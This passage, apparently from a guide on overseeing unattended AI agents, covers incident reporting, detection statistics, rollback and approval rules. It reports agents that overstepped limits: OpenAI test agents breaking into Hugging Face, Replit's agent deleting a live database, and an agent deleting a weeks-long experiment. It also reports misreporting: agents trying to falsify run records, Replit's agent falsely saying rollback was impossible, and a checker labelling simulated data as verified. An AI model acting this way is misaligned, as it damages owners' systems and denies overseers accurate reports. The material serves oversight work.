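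Nothing published about the Hugging Face intrusion suggests that it met any of the first three definitions. It could be argued that it met the fourth, because the agents tried to falsify records of their own runs and ExploitGym measures hacking ability, not deception. But the state would also have to show that their behaviour materially increased catastrophic risk. California's law may therefore not have required OpenAI to report the most serious incident it has found. New York's law, which was not yet in force, would probably have the same gap.

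The EU AI Act's reporting rules also fit this incident poorly. The agents were not the kind of high-risk system that Article 73 covers. Article 55 could apply to GPT-5.6 Sol, which was released. But Wijk and colleagues attribute about 95% of the agents to a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the Act largely exempts research and testing before release. The Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to outcomes such as serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models goes further and asks signatories to report serious cybersecurity breaches involving their models within five days.

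Whether data-breach law requires notification depends on what data the agents accessed. Hugging Face reported that the agents accessed five datasets connected with security tests, and that the only customer records they read were technical data about search queries. If those records identified people, Hugging Face might have had to notify an authority, even though OpenAI's agents caused the breach. In the Medicare case, the duty would likewise fall on the Australian agency that held any personal data. The agency could hardly have begun its assessment before 10 September unless it had discovered the access itself.

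Unwanted pages on a German wiki would probably fall outside all of these laws. The AI Security Institute's case probably would too, since the AI laws place duties on developers and providers, and an incident contained within an hour is unlikely to have caused the required kind of harm.

None of the AI laws in the table requires a developer to tell an organisation that one of the developer's agents has entered its systems. These laws require reports to governments, which may or may not pass them on. Many of OpenAI's notices to more than 100 organisations may therefore have been voluntary, unless contracts or other laws required them.

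The manufacturer could close part of this gap by promising in its contracts to send suppliers a first notice within 72 hours of suspecting that its agent had acted wrongly on their systems, even if the investigation was incomplete. Article 73 similarly allows an incomplete first report. The notice should give the period in UTC, the accounts and network addresses the agent used, its known actions, what the manufacturer does not yet know, and a contact who can answer questions. Both sides should keep their logs until they have compared them, since a supplier that deletes old entries every 30 days could otherwise lose its half of the evidence.

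## Detection speed and the errors that stay undetected

A promise to notify suppliers within 72 hours of suspecting a problem helps them only if the problem is detected quickly. Software can flag some faults within minutes. Errors that look like normal work take much more evidence to find, and the agent may base further work on them in the meantime.

### Where ten hours go

The invoice agent misread the discount rule at 11 p.m., and the manager learned of it at 9 a.m. If a program reviews the log after each run and a clerk judges the program's flags, the ten hours might divide up like this.

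| Stage | What happens | Finished | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recording | The scaffold logs the first wrong payment | 23:00 | Under a second |
| Flagging | The program starts at 06:00 and finds a discount that differs from the contract | 06:10 | 7 h 10 min |
| Waiting | The flag stays in the clerk's queue | 08:40 | 2 h 30 min |
| Judging | The clerk reads the contract and confirms the error | 08:55 | 15 min |
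| Telling | The clerk reaches the manager, who can stop payments | 09:00 | 5 min |

A faster program would save at most ten minutes. Running the same program every hour through the night would save far more, but only if the program could pause the agent or wake somebody. The 640 wrong payments were spread over seven hours, so a pause at midnight would have limited them to about 90.

An early flag is also useless if somebody judges it wrongly, as OpenAI's staff did two weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

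Errors can be detected late even when a log meets every requirement for an audit. Nian and colleagues exclude detection time from the minimum requirements for an auditable run because they treat it as a measure of an audit's quality, not of whether an audit is possible.

### When review falls behind

A clerk who spent ten seconds on each log entry would read 2,880 entries in an eight-hour day. If each night's run produced 12,000 entries, the backlog would grow by 9,120 a day. After 20 working days it would reach 182,400 entries, which would take the clerk about 63 more days to read.

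If λ entries arrive each day and the clerk reads a smaller number, μ, the backlog after n days is n(λ − μ) entries. An entry that arrives then waits n(λ − μ)/μ days to be read. Both numbers grow without limit as n increases.

A clerk who can only just keep up will also have long queues, because work arrives unevenly. In the simplest queueing model, arrivals and judging times vary at random, and the average time from flag to verdict is 1/(μ − λ) days, where μ is the average number of flags the clerk can judge in a day and λ is the average number that arrive. If the clerk can judge 100 flags a day and 80 arrive, a verdict takes an average of 0.05 days, or 24 minutes of an eight-hour day. If 99 arrive, it takes a full day. A company that wants quick verdicts therefore has to pay the clerk for some idle time.

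The company can hire more reviewers, flag fewer actions, or check only a sample. Sampling lets the company set the review workload in advance, however many actions the agent takes.

### What a random sample can find

Suppose 10 of the night's 2,000 invoices are wrong and the manager checks 50 at random. Each wrong invoice has a 2.5% chance of being in her sample. The probability that her sample includes none of the ten is about 0.975¹⁰, or 78%, so she has a 22% chance of finding at least one. To raise this to 95%, she would have to check about 520 invoices, which would take 26 hours at three minutes each.

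| Wrong invoices among 2,000 | Chance that 50 checks include one | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 1,900 |
| 10 | 22% | About 520 |
| 40 | 64% | 143 |
| 640 | Almost 100% | 8 |

When a manager compares sampled invoices with a source that reveals the error, the chance of finding it depends much more on how many invoices are wrong than on how normal each one looks. The misread discount clause affected 640 payments, none of which looked odd, yet comparing eight random invoices with the contracts would probably have exposed it. The agent processes about four invoices a minute, so the manager could make those eight checks a few minutes into a run. A single payment to the wrong supplier, however, is almost impossible to find by sampling.

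These figures hold only if the manager recognises every error she looks at. If she recognises only half, which is close to the rate in experiments where people reviewed agents' finished work, her chance of finding one of the ten falls from 22% to about 12%.

A batch can also contain many errors even when a random sample of it contains none. If 6% of invoices were wrong, 50 random checks would still find no errors 0.94⁵⁰ = 4.5% of the time. Fifty clean checks therefore show, at 95% confidence, only that the error rate is below about 6%, so a batch of 2,000 could still contain roughly 115 wrong invoices. At the same confidence level, n clean checks put the rate below about 3/n, so showing that it is below 0.5% takes about 600 clean checks.

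The manager can collect that many over 12 nights of 50 checks, as long as the agent, its instructions and the mix of invoices stay the same. If the agent gets ten invoices wrong every night and she recognises each one she sees, she will find the first after 4.5 nights on average. There is a 5% chance that she will still have found none after 12 nights, when the agent will have made 120 errors.

### Detecting a change in the error rate

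A few errors are normal, so the manager also needs a rule for deciding when they show that the agent has become worse. The Shewhart chart, an early method from industrial quality control, raises an alarm when the latest item or batch looks abnormal. Because it doesn't use earlier results, it can miss a small, lasting change. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page introduced the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. The lecture slides *Statistical Process Control* (2026) explain that CUSUM keeps a running total of the evidence.

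The total starts at zero. Each reviewed item adds a score ℓ, and the total never falls below zero:

Wₙ = max(0, Wₙ₋₁ + ℓₙ)

The score is the logarithm of the ratio between the result's probability if the agent has become faulty and its probability if the agent is working normally. Suppose 1% of invoices are normally wrong and the manager wants to detect a rise to 10%. A wrong invoice scores ln(0.10/0.01) = 2.30 and a correct one scores ln(0.90/0.99) = −0.095. About 24 correct invoices cancel out a wrong one, so errors at the usual rate rarely build up. If the alarm threshold is 9.21, four wrong invoices in a row will reach it, as will five in a series of 29.

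A lower threshold lets the manager detect a change sooner but makes false alarms more likely. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) gives an example with simulated measurements whose average rises after the 500th, by an amount too small to see in a plot. With a threshold of 2, CUSUM detected the change 60 measurements after it occurred. A threshold of 1 would have been faster but would have caused a false alarm at the 112th measurement.

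Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for Reacting to a Change in Distribution*, proposed simple rules that come close to the best possible performance. No rule gives the shortest delay for every possible time of change, so Lorden judged each rule by its average delay in the worst case, over all possible times of change and all possible earlier results. He showed that, by this standard, CUSUM approaches the shortest possible delay as false alarms become rarer. Others later proved that a slightly modified version of CUSUM is exactly optimal.

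The delay, counted in reviewed items, is roughly

delay ≈ ln(A) / D

where A is the average number of items between false alarms. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how distinguishable faulty behaviour is from normal behaviour. If the error rate rises from p to q,

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

Once the agent has become faulty, each item adds D to the total on average, and the total must reach a threshold of about ln(A). The next table allows one false alarm per 10,000 reviewed items, so ln(A) is 9.21.

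| Error rate rises from 1% to | D | Reviewed items before the alarm | Nights at 50 checks | Extra wrong invoices by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.144 | 64 | 1.3 | 230 |
| 5% | 0.041 | 223 | 4.5 | 360 |
| 2% | 0.0039 | 2,350 | 47 | 940 |

The smallest rise does the most damage before anyone detects it. A rise to 2% produces only 20 extra wrong invoices a night, but it goes undetected for 47 nights.

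Reducing false alarms adds comparatively little delay, because A enters the formula only through its logarithm. Allowing one false alarm per 100,000 items instead of one per 10,000 lengthens every delay by 25%. Making errors easier to recognise has a much larger effect on delay, because it raises D.

### What the calculation assumes

The formula is accurate only when false alarms are very rare. Here it is conservative, since a threshold of 9.21 produces fewer than one false alarm per 10,000 items. Tuning the threshold to average exactly one false alarm per 10,000 items would cut the delays to roughly 40 items for a rise to 10% and 670 for a rise to 2%. The rise to 2% would still take about 17 times as long to detect.

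The calculation also assumes the manager knows both error rates in advance. She can estimate the usual rate from past reviews, but she can't know how bad a future fault will be. *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection* (2009) studies a version of CUSUM for cases where the normal and faulty behaviour are known only within limits. This version takes longer to detect a fault than a detector built for the true rates would.

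The theory assumes that each result is independent of the others. An agent's errors tend to come in clusters, for example when one supplier sends 30 illegible invoices, and a cluster can trigger an alarm even though the agent hasn't changed. *Quickest Change Detection* (2012) describes extensions of the theory to results that depend on one another, but to use them the manager would need a model of how her agent's errors cluster.

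CUSUM detects lasting changes from normal. If the agent has misread the discount clause since its first night, and the manager measured the usual error rate without checking discounts, CUSUM will treat the fault as normal.

For subtle errors, the most important assumption is that the reviewer classifies every item correctly. If she recognises only half of the errors, a rise from 1% to 10% looks to her like a rise from 0.5% to 5%. D falls to 0.071 and the delay doubles to about 130 items. If she recognises none, faulty and normal work look identical and D is zero. Any alarm will then be unrelated to the rise in errors, however many items she reviews.

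### How early errors spread

These calculations treat each invoice separately, but later steps of an agent's run use the results of earlier ones. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) traced 95 failed runs back to the point where the error entered. Nearly all were runs by teams of agents answering questions. In the 88 runs they could measure, the median error entered 18% of the way through, and the median distance from there to the visible symptom was 67% of the run. That distance is long partly because they counted the final wrong answer or the end of the run as the symptom.

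The evidence needed to stop the error had often arrived much earlier. In 68 of the 95 runs, a message or a tool's result contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that some gyms' distances were "simulated" but still reported those gyms as verified. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response completely removed the error. Usually the agents changed their next action but kept the mistaken belief behind the error. The invoice agent would do the same if it cancelled one wrong payment but kept its wrong reading of "early payment".

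Claude did all the annotation for this study, and no human checked a sample of it. In 52 of the 88 runs, the point of entry was within one step of the decisive mistake that people had marked earlier, which gives the annotation some outside support. The study includes only failed runs, so it can't show how often agents use such evidence to save a run.

Human annotators confirmed the timing in a larger study of coding agents. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, examined 1,184 failed runs with a median length of 27 steps. The decisive error came at a median of step 7. The agents could no longer recover after around step 12, and the first visible sign of trouble came at around step 16. In one run, a command to enter a project's folder failed silently at step 2. The agent built an entire website in the wrong folder and got its first error message at step 23.

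The researchers also tested whether a second model could catch such failures as they developed. It read only the beginning of each run and judged whether the run was already beyond recovery. It identified 18.2% of the unrecoverable runs when it was given only the task's name, and 28.8% when it was also given the task's main requirements. The difference depended on the kind of error.

| Cause of the failure | Recognised from the task's name | Recognised with the requirements |
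|---|---|---|
| Obstacle in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False assumption | 15% | 32% |
| Missing knowledge | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

Errors or repeated actions usually reveal that an agent has hit an obstacle. But an agent that neglects a requirement may work smoothly to the end, so a monitor needs to know the requirement to notice the failure. Even with that information, the monitor flagged fewer than 9% of failures before they became unrecoverable. The agents used models from 2025, and newer ones may fail at different points, but a newer monitor would still need to know what the task required.

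Errors tend to lead to more errors. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in programming, computer use and science. Where they had labels for every step, a step was 11 to 14 times as likely to be wrong if the previous one was wrong. This ratio probably overstates how much one error causes the next, because difficult tasks make every step more likely to fail.

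After their first mistake, agents completed the task in only 30.5% of runs, and in 38.5% they never detected the mistake. Programming agents often overlooked their mistakes but recovered because the software they were working on produced clear feedback, which the invoice agent doesn't get on its discounts.

A run can also cause damage and still pass its final check. Rahman and colleagues describe an agent that ran out of disk space while building a project and deleted the largest folder it could find. The agent finished the project and the run counted as solved, but the folder had held the only copy of an experiment that had taken weeks to compute. A reviewer who looked only at the finished project would have had no reason to search for the loss.

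### Before, during and after a run

Waiting longer gives a reviewer more evidence, but it is hard to measure how much that evidence helps. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark that tests detection methods at three points. Before a run, a method has only the agent's task and permissions. During the run it has the steps so far, and afterwards it has the whole trace. The benchmark contains 1,187 agent configurations and 1,162 recorded runs.

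The researchers tested how well different methods could identify, before a run, the permissions an agent didn't need. They scored answers with F1, which is 1 for a perfect list of unnecessary permissions and falls with both omissions and false alarms. Flagging every permission scored 0.601, and a language model did modestly better at 0.695. On one of the six data sources, a rule that used only the order of the permissions scored 1, because whoever assembled that source had always listed the necessary permission first. A high score on that source is therefore not evidence that a method can judge permissions.

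Checks of this kind can limit what an agent is able to do wrong, but they can't show what it will do. Before the run, the manufacturer could find out that its agent has permission to change suppliers' bank details, but not that the agent will misread a discount.

Methods had to predict failure from the first 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of a run's steps. Their score is the probability that they rank a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing scores 0.5. On 376 programming runs, one of the better methods scored 0.81 after a quarter of the run and 0.81 at the end, so the later steps do not seem to have improved its predictions.

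However, the early score is misleading. Failed runs in this collection tended to be shorter, and a method that used only the size of the first quarter scored 0.79. The size of that quarter indicates the length of the whole run, which isn't available to a live monitor. On 660 customer-service runs, where length was a poor predictor of failure, no method reached 0.70 at any point. One scored 0.63 after a quarter of the run and 0.66 at the end.

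After each failed run, language models had to find the step that caused the failure. The best of the eleven in the main comparison, GPT-5.5, found it in 45% of 126 runs, while random guessing found it in 12%. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, tested separately, found it in 45% to 50%. Rahman and colleagues used longer runs and got lower figures. The best of their six models located the first mistake in 27% of programming runs and 32% of computer-use runs. A much smaller model that they trained only for this task did better than all six, so the models may miss mistakes because they lack suitable training as well as evidence.

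The three sets of CatchBench scores are based on different questions, so they don't show that one point in time is better than another. Only the comparison within a run uses the same question and data, and the extra evidence helped little there. Even with the complete trace, a reviewer may miss the error.

### Combining fast alarms with random audits

A company can combine quick checks with thorough ones by having software look for obvious faults all night and having the clerk audit a random sample in the morning. The alarms would stop the agent within minutes if it began paying every invoice twice, and the audit would eventually find errors that trigger no alarm. The audit must include invoices that the software did not flag, or it will miss the same errors the software missed.

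This is better than using either method alone, but it does not speed up the detection of errors that only the audit can find. If ten such errors occur each night, a daily audit of 50 invoices still takes an average of 4.5 nights to find the first. The alarms may even lengthen the delay, because the clerk has to review them too. If alarms take up 30 of the clerk's 50 daily checks, the audit shrinks to 20 invoices and the average rises to more than ten nights. Detecting a rise in the error rate from 1% to 2% would take 118 nights instead of 47. A company should therefore reserve time for the audit, even in weeks with many alarms.

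The combination works best when each error found in the audit leads to a new automatic check. Once the clerk has found the discount error, software can check every later invoice against a table of the contracts' terms and detect the same error within minutes. For errors that software can recognise reliably, checking all 2,000 invoices would also reveal, in little more than one night, that their rate had risen from 1% to 2%. The trade-off disappears for these errors, but a new kind of error still goes undetected until the audit.

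Some errors would escape both methods. An audit that only compared payments with the ledger would pass all 640 wrong ones, however large the sample. The manufacturer might then learn of the error only when a supplier complained of being underpaid.

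## Undoing actions and deciding which need approval first

When a supplier complains of being underpaid, the manufacturer can still pay the missing 2%. If the agent had paid a fraudster's account instead, the money might be gone even if the manager noticed the next morning. Finding an error helps only while someone can still act on it, so a company needs to know which of its agent's actions it can undo and decide which of the others to approve in advance.

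### Four means of repair

| Means | How it works | What it cannot reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Snapshot | Copies the state of a whole system so that somebody can restore it later | Anything outside that system |
| Version history | Keeps earlier versions of each file or record | Changes to items without a history; what people learned from the wrong version |
| Compensating action | Offsets the first action with a second, such as a refund | Lost time, fees, and whatever others did in between |
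| Hold | Delays an email or payment so that somebody can cancel it | Anything already released |

*Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for undoing an action completely. Somebody must have a full record of the earlier state, whoever restores it must already have the authority to do so, and no outsider can have seen the change or acted on it. An email to the wrong supplier fails the third condition even if a manager later deletes it.

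Compensating actions are useful when an action cannot be fully undone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) traces them to the saga, a 1987 method for long database jobs that pairs every step with an offsetting step. If the job fails partway through, the system runs the offsetting steps in reverse order. The invoice agent could cancel a payment and then reverse the ledger entry, but it could only follow a wrong email with a correction. Wang and colleagues note that compensation can itself fail, as it would if a supplier refused to return an overpayment.

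Restoring an agent to an earlier state can also cause a new error. *ACRFence* (2026) warns that a restored agent may repeat a payment under a new reference number, which the bank accepts as a separate transaction. According to Wang and colleagues, repeating an action is safe only if evidence shows the first attempt failed, if a repeat has no further effect, or if the receiving system discards duplicates. The manufacturer's scaffold could give each invoice one fixed payment reference and have the bank refuse any reference it has already received.

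### GoEX and checking after execution

*GoEX* (Patil, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) made an early case for letting agents act first. It describes a system for running actions that a language model proposes. At the time, people usually checked a model's code or commands before running them. *GoEX* argues that it is often much easier to judge the result, because code is hard to understand. It calls checking the result afterward "post-facto validation" and proposes two safeguards, undo and damage confinement.

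To undo a request to an outside service, GoEX looks in a table for a matching reverse request. If the table has none, the language model writes one, and GoEX records whether it worked. This aims to limit the model to at most one mistake for each kind of request. The first attempt can still fail, so developers who need a guarantee can fill in the table themselves and restrict the agent to the requests the table covers.

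GoEX offers two methods for undoing database changes. The model can write a reversing command, which GoEX first tests on a small mock database. Alternatively, the database can keep the change provisional until the user confirms it. The second method guarantees that the user can reverse the change, but other users may have to wait. For example, an accounts department's ledger might stay locked until a manager arrives to confirm a change.

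Damage confinement restricts what an agent can do, for cases where an action can't be undone. A user might let an agent read emails but not send them. GoEX searched the user's request for the names of services and released only the matching passwords and keys, so a request about Slack messages would not give the agent access to a bank account. This would do little to restrict the invoice agent, which needs the bank for its ordinary work. A limit on the size of each payment would protect the manufacturer better.

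Patil and colleagues did not measure how often GoEX's undo requests worked. They accepted that checking the process is sometimes better than checking the result, for example in an audit report.

### Tests of rollback for agents

Later researchers have tested rollback on working agents. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saved an agent's files and working context before each of the model's decisions. An agent that got stuck could return to an earlier point with a summary of what had gone wrong. GPT-5.4 completed 62.2% of 82 engineering assignments without this system and 87.8% with it. In one assignment, an agent using GPT-5.4 mini ran a tool with the wrong setting and overwrote six files it was supposed to preserve. It rewound to just before that step, which restored the files and kept its earlier repairs.

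Whenever these agents submitted their work, a program told them the first requirement they had failed, but the invoice agent has no such help. AgentRewind also cannot undo network requests or changes to outside services, because it restores only the files in the agent's workspace.

*Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) extends rollback to outside databases. The system saves the old values before the agent changes a row and restores them in reverse order during a rollback. It blocks any database request that it can't reverse. It added 3% to the completion time in a test of 50 database tasks. So far its remote undo works only for SQL databases, and it assumes that nobody else changes the data the agent is using, which would often be untrue of a shared ledger.

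Outgoing messages need a different approach. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) holds them in an outbox and releases them only after checking the whole chain of steps behind them. It stopped the harmful action in all 45 workflows of the main test, while methods based on existing defences stopped 14. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk Cordon is designed to detect, so the perfect score is little evidence of how well it handles other risks. They acknowledge that Cordon cannot physically undo an action once it has been released.

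Rollback works best when a system quickly shows that something has gone wrong. In STRATUS, a 2025 system whose agents repair cloud services, an undo agent lists executed actions and reverses them if a measure of the fault's severity gets worse, according to *POLAR* (2026). *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS's success rate on two benchmarks was at least 1.5 times that of earlier agents. Rollback works less well for errors that produce no such signal, such as a misread discount clause.

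### When an undo destroys later work

By the time the accounts manager finds an error, her colleagues may have changed the same records. Waghmare and Sufi's tests included eight cases in which somebody had edited a file after the agent. Restoring the saved copy erased the later edit in all eight. A method that removed only the agent's change preserved the colleague's work in the four cases where the edits were in different paragraphs. In the other four, the edits overlapped and the method left the decision to a person.

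Version history had a similar weakness. Git, a program that tracks changes to files, has a command that removes the latest saved change. When a colleague had saved a change after the agent did, the command removed the colleague's change from the project's current history and left the agent's in place. In a database test, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row somebody had since added. The database then looked as it had before the agent started, so comparing it with the old copy would not have revealed the lost row.

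These were small, artificial files and databases, and no edits happened during the undo. They still show why a mistake is harder to repair when it is discovered late. If the manager restores last night's ledger at noon, she also loses the morning's work.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a live database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software (Nolan, 2025, *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*). The database belonged to Jason Lemkin, founder of SaaStr, which runs a community for entrepreneurs. According to his posts, which LatestLY reproduced, the agent claimed that rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway and recovered his data.

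A Replit spokesperson later said that the agent had "hallucinated" the claim, according to IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?*. The Stack found that Replit's documentation described a rollback that included database changes, but the documentation referred to the "development environment". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the lost data came from the production database, so a reader could reasonably have doubted whether the feature applied until someone tried it.

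Replit changed the agent so that it searched the documentation before giving such advice. Replit also began separating customers' development databases from their live ones. The separation matters more because it can prevent the deletion, while better advice only helps afterwards.

An agent's statements about what people can recover need checking like the rest of its self-report. Lemkin might have abandoned data that he could restore. It could be worse if an agent made the opposite mistake and deleted something it wrongly believed was backed up. The manufacturer could guard against both mistakes by restoring a recent copy of its ledger to a spare computer every month and recording what came back and how long it took.

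### A rule for asking first

An approval request takes up somebody's time, and it prevents harm only if the action is wrong and the approver notices. A company can compare the cost with the benefit using six quantities:

- p is the chance that the action is wrong.
- q is the chance that an approver would notice.
- h is the harm per hour while the error stands.
- D is the number of hours until somebody finds and undoes it.
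- I is the harm and repair cost that remain.
- a is the cost of asking.

If the agent acts first, the expected cost of an error is p(hD + I). If it asks first, the company pays a, and the approver still misses a share 1 − q of the errors, so the expected cost is a + (1 − q)p(hD + I). Asking is cheaper when

q × p × (hD + I) > a

Suppose q is 0.5, p is 0.005, h is $0.50, D is 10 hours, and a is $0.50, which pays for one minute at $30 an hour.

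| Action | I | Expected saving from approval | Cost of asking | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft ledger entry | $5 | 0.5 × 0.005 × (5 + 5) = $0.025 | $0.50 | Act first |
| Supplier payment | $2,000 | 0.5 × 0.005 × (5 + 2,000) = $5.01 | $0.50 | Ask first |

With these figures, approval pays whenever an error would cost more than $200 in total.

The rule treats each request separately, but approving 1,912 payments at a minute each would take 32 hours, and approval fatigue would lower q. If q fell to 5%, as it did late in Anthropic's test sessions, requiring approval for a payment would save about 50 cents, the same as the approval costs.

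Software can check payments first, because comparing every payee with the supplier list costs almost nothing per payment. If it stopped 90% of the wrong payments, p would fall to 0.0005 for the rest, and a person's approval would again save only about 50 cents. Assuming that each wrong payment caught during a 24-hour hold cost $5 to put right, the hold could also replace approval, but only if checks during it found about 90% of the wrong payments, far more than a random sample of 50 would find.

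The burden of asking also includes waiting. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that can search for a piece of information it needs or ask a busy person for it. When the burden of asking is low, the agent should ask at once, but at the highest burden in the example it should search six times first. The invoice agent should likewise read the contract before it asks about a discount. If it still has to ask, it can set that payment aside and continue with the other invoices.

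Approvers also block some correct payments by mistake. If they blocked 2% of them and each delay cost $10, asking for approval would cost about 20 cents more per payment.

### How poor estimates weaken the rule

The answer for supplier payments changes if p is below about one in 2,000. The manager would need about 6,000 error-free checks to show this. *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (2026) points out that p is a property of the agent, not the task, so the company has to re-estimate it whenever it changes the model.

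Using an average p can also make it harder to spot the actions that most need approval. Suppose 20% of the agent's forty guessed order numbers are wrong, while almost all its other entries are right. The overall error rate might still be about 0.5%, but requiring approval for a draft entry based on a guess would save an average of 0.5 × 0.2 × $10 = $1, twice the cost of asking.

The harm that remains after an undo, I, is at least as hard to judge. Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools into five classes, from no effect to irreversible. When one of them reviewed a selection, mostly by approving an AI system's suggestions in batches, only 75 of 148 ratings matched the original labels, and 67 of the other 73 were more severe. Two attempts to classify the same action can easily disagree, though a review done this way does not show which ratings were right.

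Rare disasters are easy to leave out of I. If one in 1,000 wrong draft entries led to a $200,000 tax error, the average I would rise from $5 to $205, which is over the $200 limit, and the agent should ask first. Slow detection can have the same effect. At 50 cents an hour, the cost of a wrong draft entry passes $200 after about 16 days, so acting first is sensible only if somebody will review the entry soon.

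The rule also understates the value of a question that affects many actions. If the agent had asked about "early payment" once, the answer would have covered 640 payments. With the same p and q and a cost of $10 for each wrong payment, that question would have saved $16 on average. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reaches a related conclusion about errors that spread from one unreviewed action to the next. In its example, reviewing an action costs three times the harm the action would cause by itself, yet the policy with the lowest total cost still reviews about a fifth of the actions.

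A simpler rule avoids these estimates. *Magentic-UI* (2025) describes a system for people working alongside agents, in which a model requests approval for any action that is irreversible or potentially harmful, and whenever the model is unsure. But that rule ignores how likely an error is, and the invoice agent would have to ask about nearly every payment and email. Classifying actions by whether people can undo them may not reduce the number of requests either. On records of 1,209 harmless runs, Waghmare and Sufi's system would have asked for approval 1,904 times, compared with 1,895 for a rule based on whether an action reads or changes data.

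The manufacturer can start with actions where even a large error in its estimates would not change the decision. If a wrong change to a supplier's bank details could misdirect $50,000 of later payments, approval would save about $125 on average, and would still be worthwhile if p were a hundred times lower. A routine draft entry could go ahead without approval even if p were ten times higher. For actions in between, the manager could require approval at first and relax the requirement as her audits improve her estimates.

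## Unattended operation and hidden operation

Each time the manufacturer stops requiring an approval, the manager depends more on what she can learn afterwards. An agent that nobody watches is only unattended as long as its owner can still learn what it did. It is hidden if people entitled to know about its work, or about a material part of it, do not know. The two look the same while running overnight, so a company needs another way to tell them apart.

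### Four agents in one company

Suppose the manufacturer runs four agents at night.

- The invoice agent leaves a report every morning. The scaffold writes its log and sends a copy to a server that the agent cannot reach.
- The price agent compares suppliers' prices and updates the purchasing catalogue. The clerk who set it up has left the company. The scaffold still writes a full log, but nobody who works there knows that the log or the agent exists.
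- The stock agent reorders parts. Each morning it reports the orders it placed, but not the ones that failed.
- The collections agent emails customers whose payments are late. The accounts manager reads its emails the next day, but it signs them "Anna Reed, Accounts", and customers believe that a person wrote them.

Three questions separate these cases.

| Agent | Who is entitled to know? | Can they find out? | Does the agent control what they learn? |
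|---|---|---|---|
| Invoice agent | Accounts manager, external auditor | Yes, from the report, the log and the bank's records | Only in the parts of the report that it writes |
| Price agent | Head of purchasing | Not in practice, because she does not know to look | No |
| Stock agent | Production manager | Only if he checks the log or the suppliers' confirmations | Yes, unless he checks |
| Collections agent | Accounts manager; customers | The manager can, but customers cannot tell from the emails | Not for the manager, but largely for the customers |

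The price agent's work is hidden from the company, even though nobody has lied about it and its log might satisfy an auditor. Intent matters in deciding who deserves blame, but a wrong price stays in the catalogue for just as long whether somebody concealed the agent or forgot about it.

When the stock agent runs unattended, its failures can stay hidden even if every line of its report is true. If it attempts 400 orders and 30 fail, the report may list only the 370 that succeeded, and the production manager discovers the failures when a machine runs out of parts. Software could easily fix this by showing the number of attempted orders beside the number that suppliers confirmed.

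The collections agent operates unattended by the manager and hidden from the customers. The customers are entitled to know that they are dealing with software, though not to see the manufacturer's logs or instructions. Article 50 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since August 2026, requires providers to design AI systems that deal directly with people so that those people know they are dealing with AI, unless that is obvious.

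An agent's work is hidden from a person if she is entitled to know a material fact about it and either cannot realistically find it out or has to rely on the agent to reveal it. The word "realistically" matters because a log can be too long to use. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) cites a test in which five cooperating agents had to name the westernmost and easternmost cities where US presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, which would take half an hour to read at 240 words a minute.

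An error can go undetected without being hidden in this sense. When the invoice agent misread the discount rule, the manager could have compared any payment in the log with its contract.

Whether an operation is hidden can also depend on the person and the fact in question. In the Hugging Face intrusion, OpenAI knew about the test but not the break-in, while Hugging Face knew about the break-in but not whose agents were responsible.

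### The duty to inform in agency law

When one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal), agency law already governs what the agent must tell the principal. Under the American rules, summarised in the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an agent must make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that the agent knows or should know, if they are material to the agent's duties or the principal would evidently want them. The principal does not have to ask. An employee who reported only the successful stock orders would probably breach this duty.

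An agent's duty to inform its principal has limits. The principal can agree to be told less, and the agent need not pass on a fact if doing so would violate a stronger duty to someone else.

The *Restatement*'s commentary treats computer programs, such as the invoice agent, as instruments of the people who use them rather than as legal agents, so any legal duty falls on those people. The law lets human agents keep the accounts of their principal's money, and a principal can sue or dismiss an agent who falsifies those accounts. The manufacturer cannot sue or dismiss a language model, so it needs a record that the model did not write.

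The law even lets human agents conceal whom they work for. But an agent who buys land for an undisclosed principal generally becomes a party to the contract, so the seller can enforce it against the agent. A customer who relies on a promise from "Anna Reed" has no human agent to hold responsible and would have a claim only against the manufacturer.

### Eight principles and the reasons for them

The four cases suggest eight principles for an agent that works unattended.

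The owner should know that the agent is running, because every other safeguard needs a person to use it. The manufacturer could keep a register that gives each agent a named owner, a purpose and an end date. The scheduler should refuse to start any agent that is not on the register, because people would forget to add some agents if registration relied on memory.

The agent should act under its own identity. Auth0's *Closing the Audit Gap in Human-to-Agent Delegation* notes that an agent often acts with credentials issued to a user, so an ordinary log appears to show the user doing the agent's work. Auth0 sells software to address this, but the problem is real. If the collections agent used the manager's email account, an investigator could not tell its emails from hers. A customer who receives a mistaken demand also needs to know whom to contact and whether a person has looked at the case.

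Something other than the agent should make the record. Otherwise the agent controls what everybody else can learn, however honest it usually is.

Reports should arrive without being requested, because people ask only about what they already suspect. A missing report should also trigger an alert. If the invoice agent crashes at midnight, the manager might not notice that its report hasn't come, so separate software should alert her if none has arrived by 6:30.

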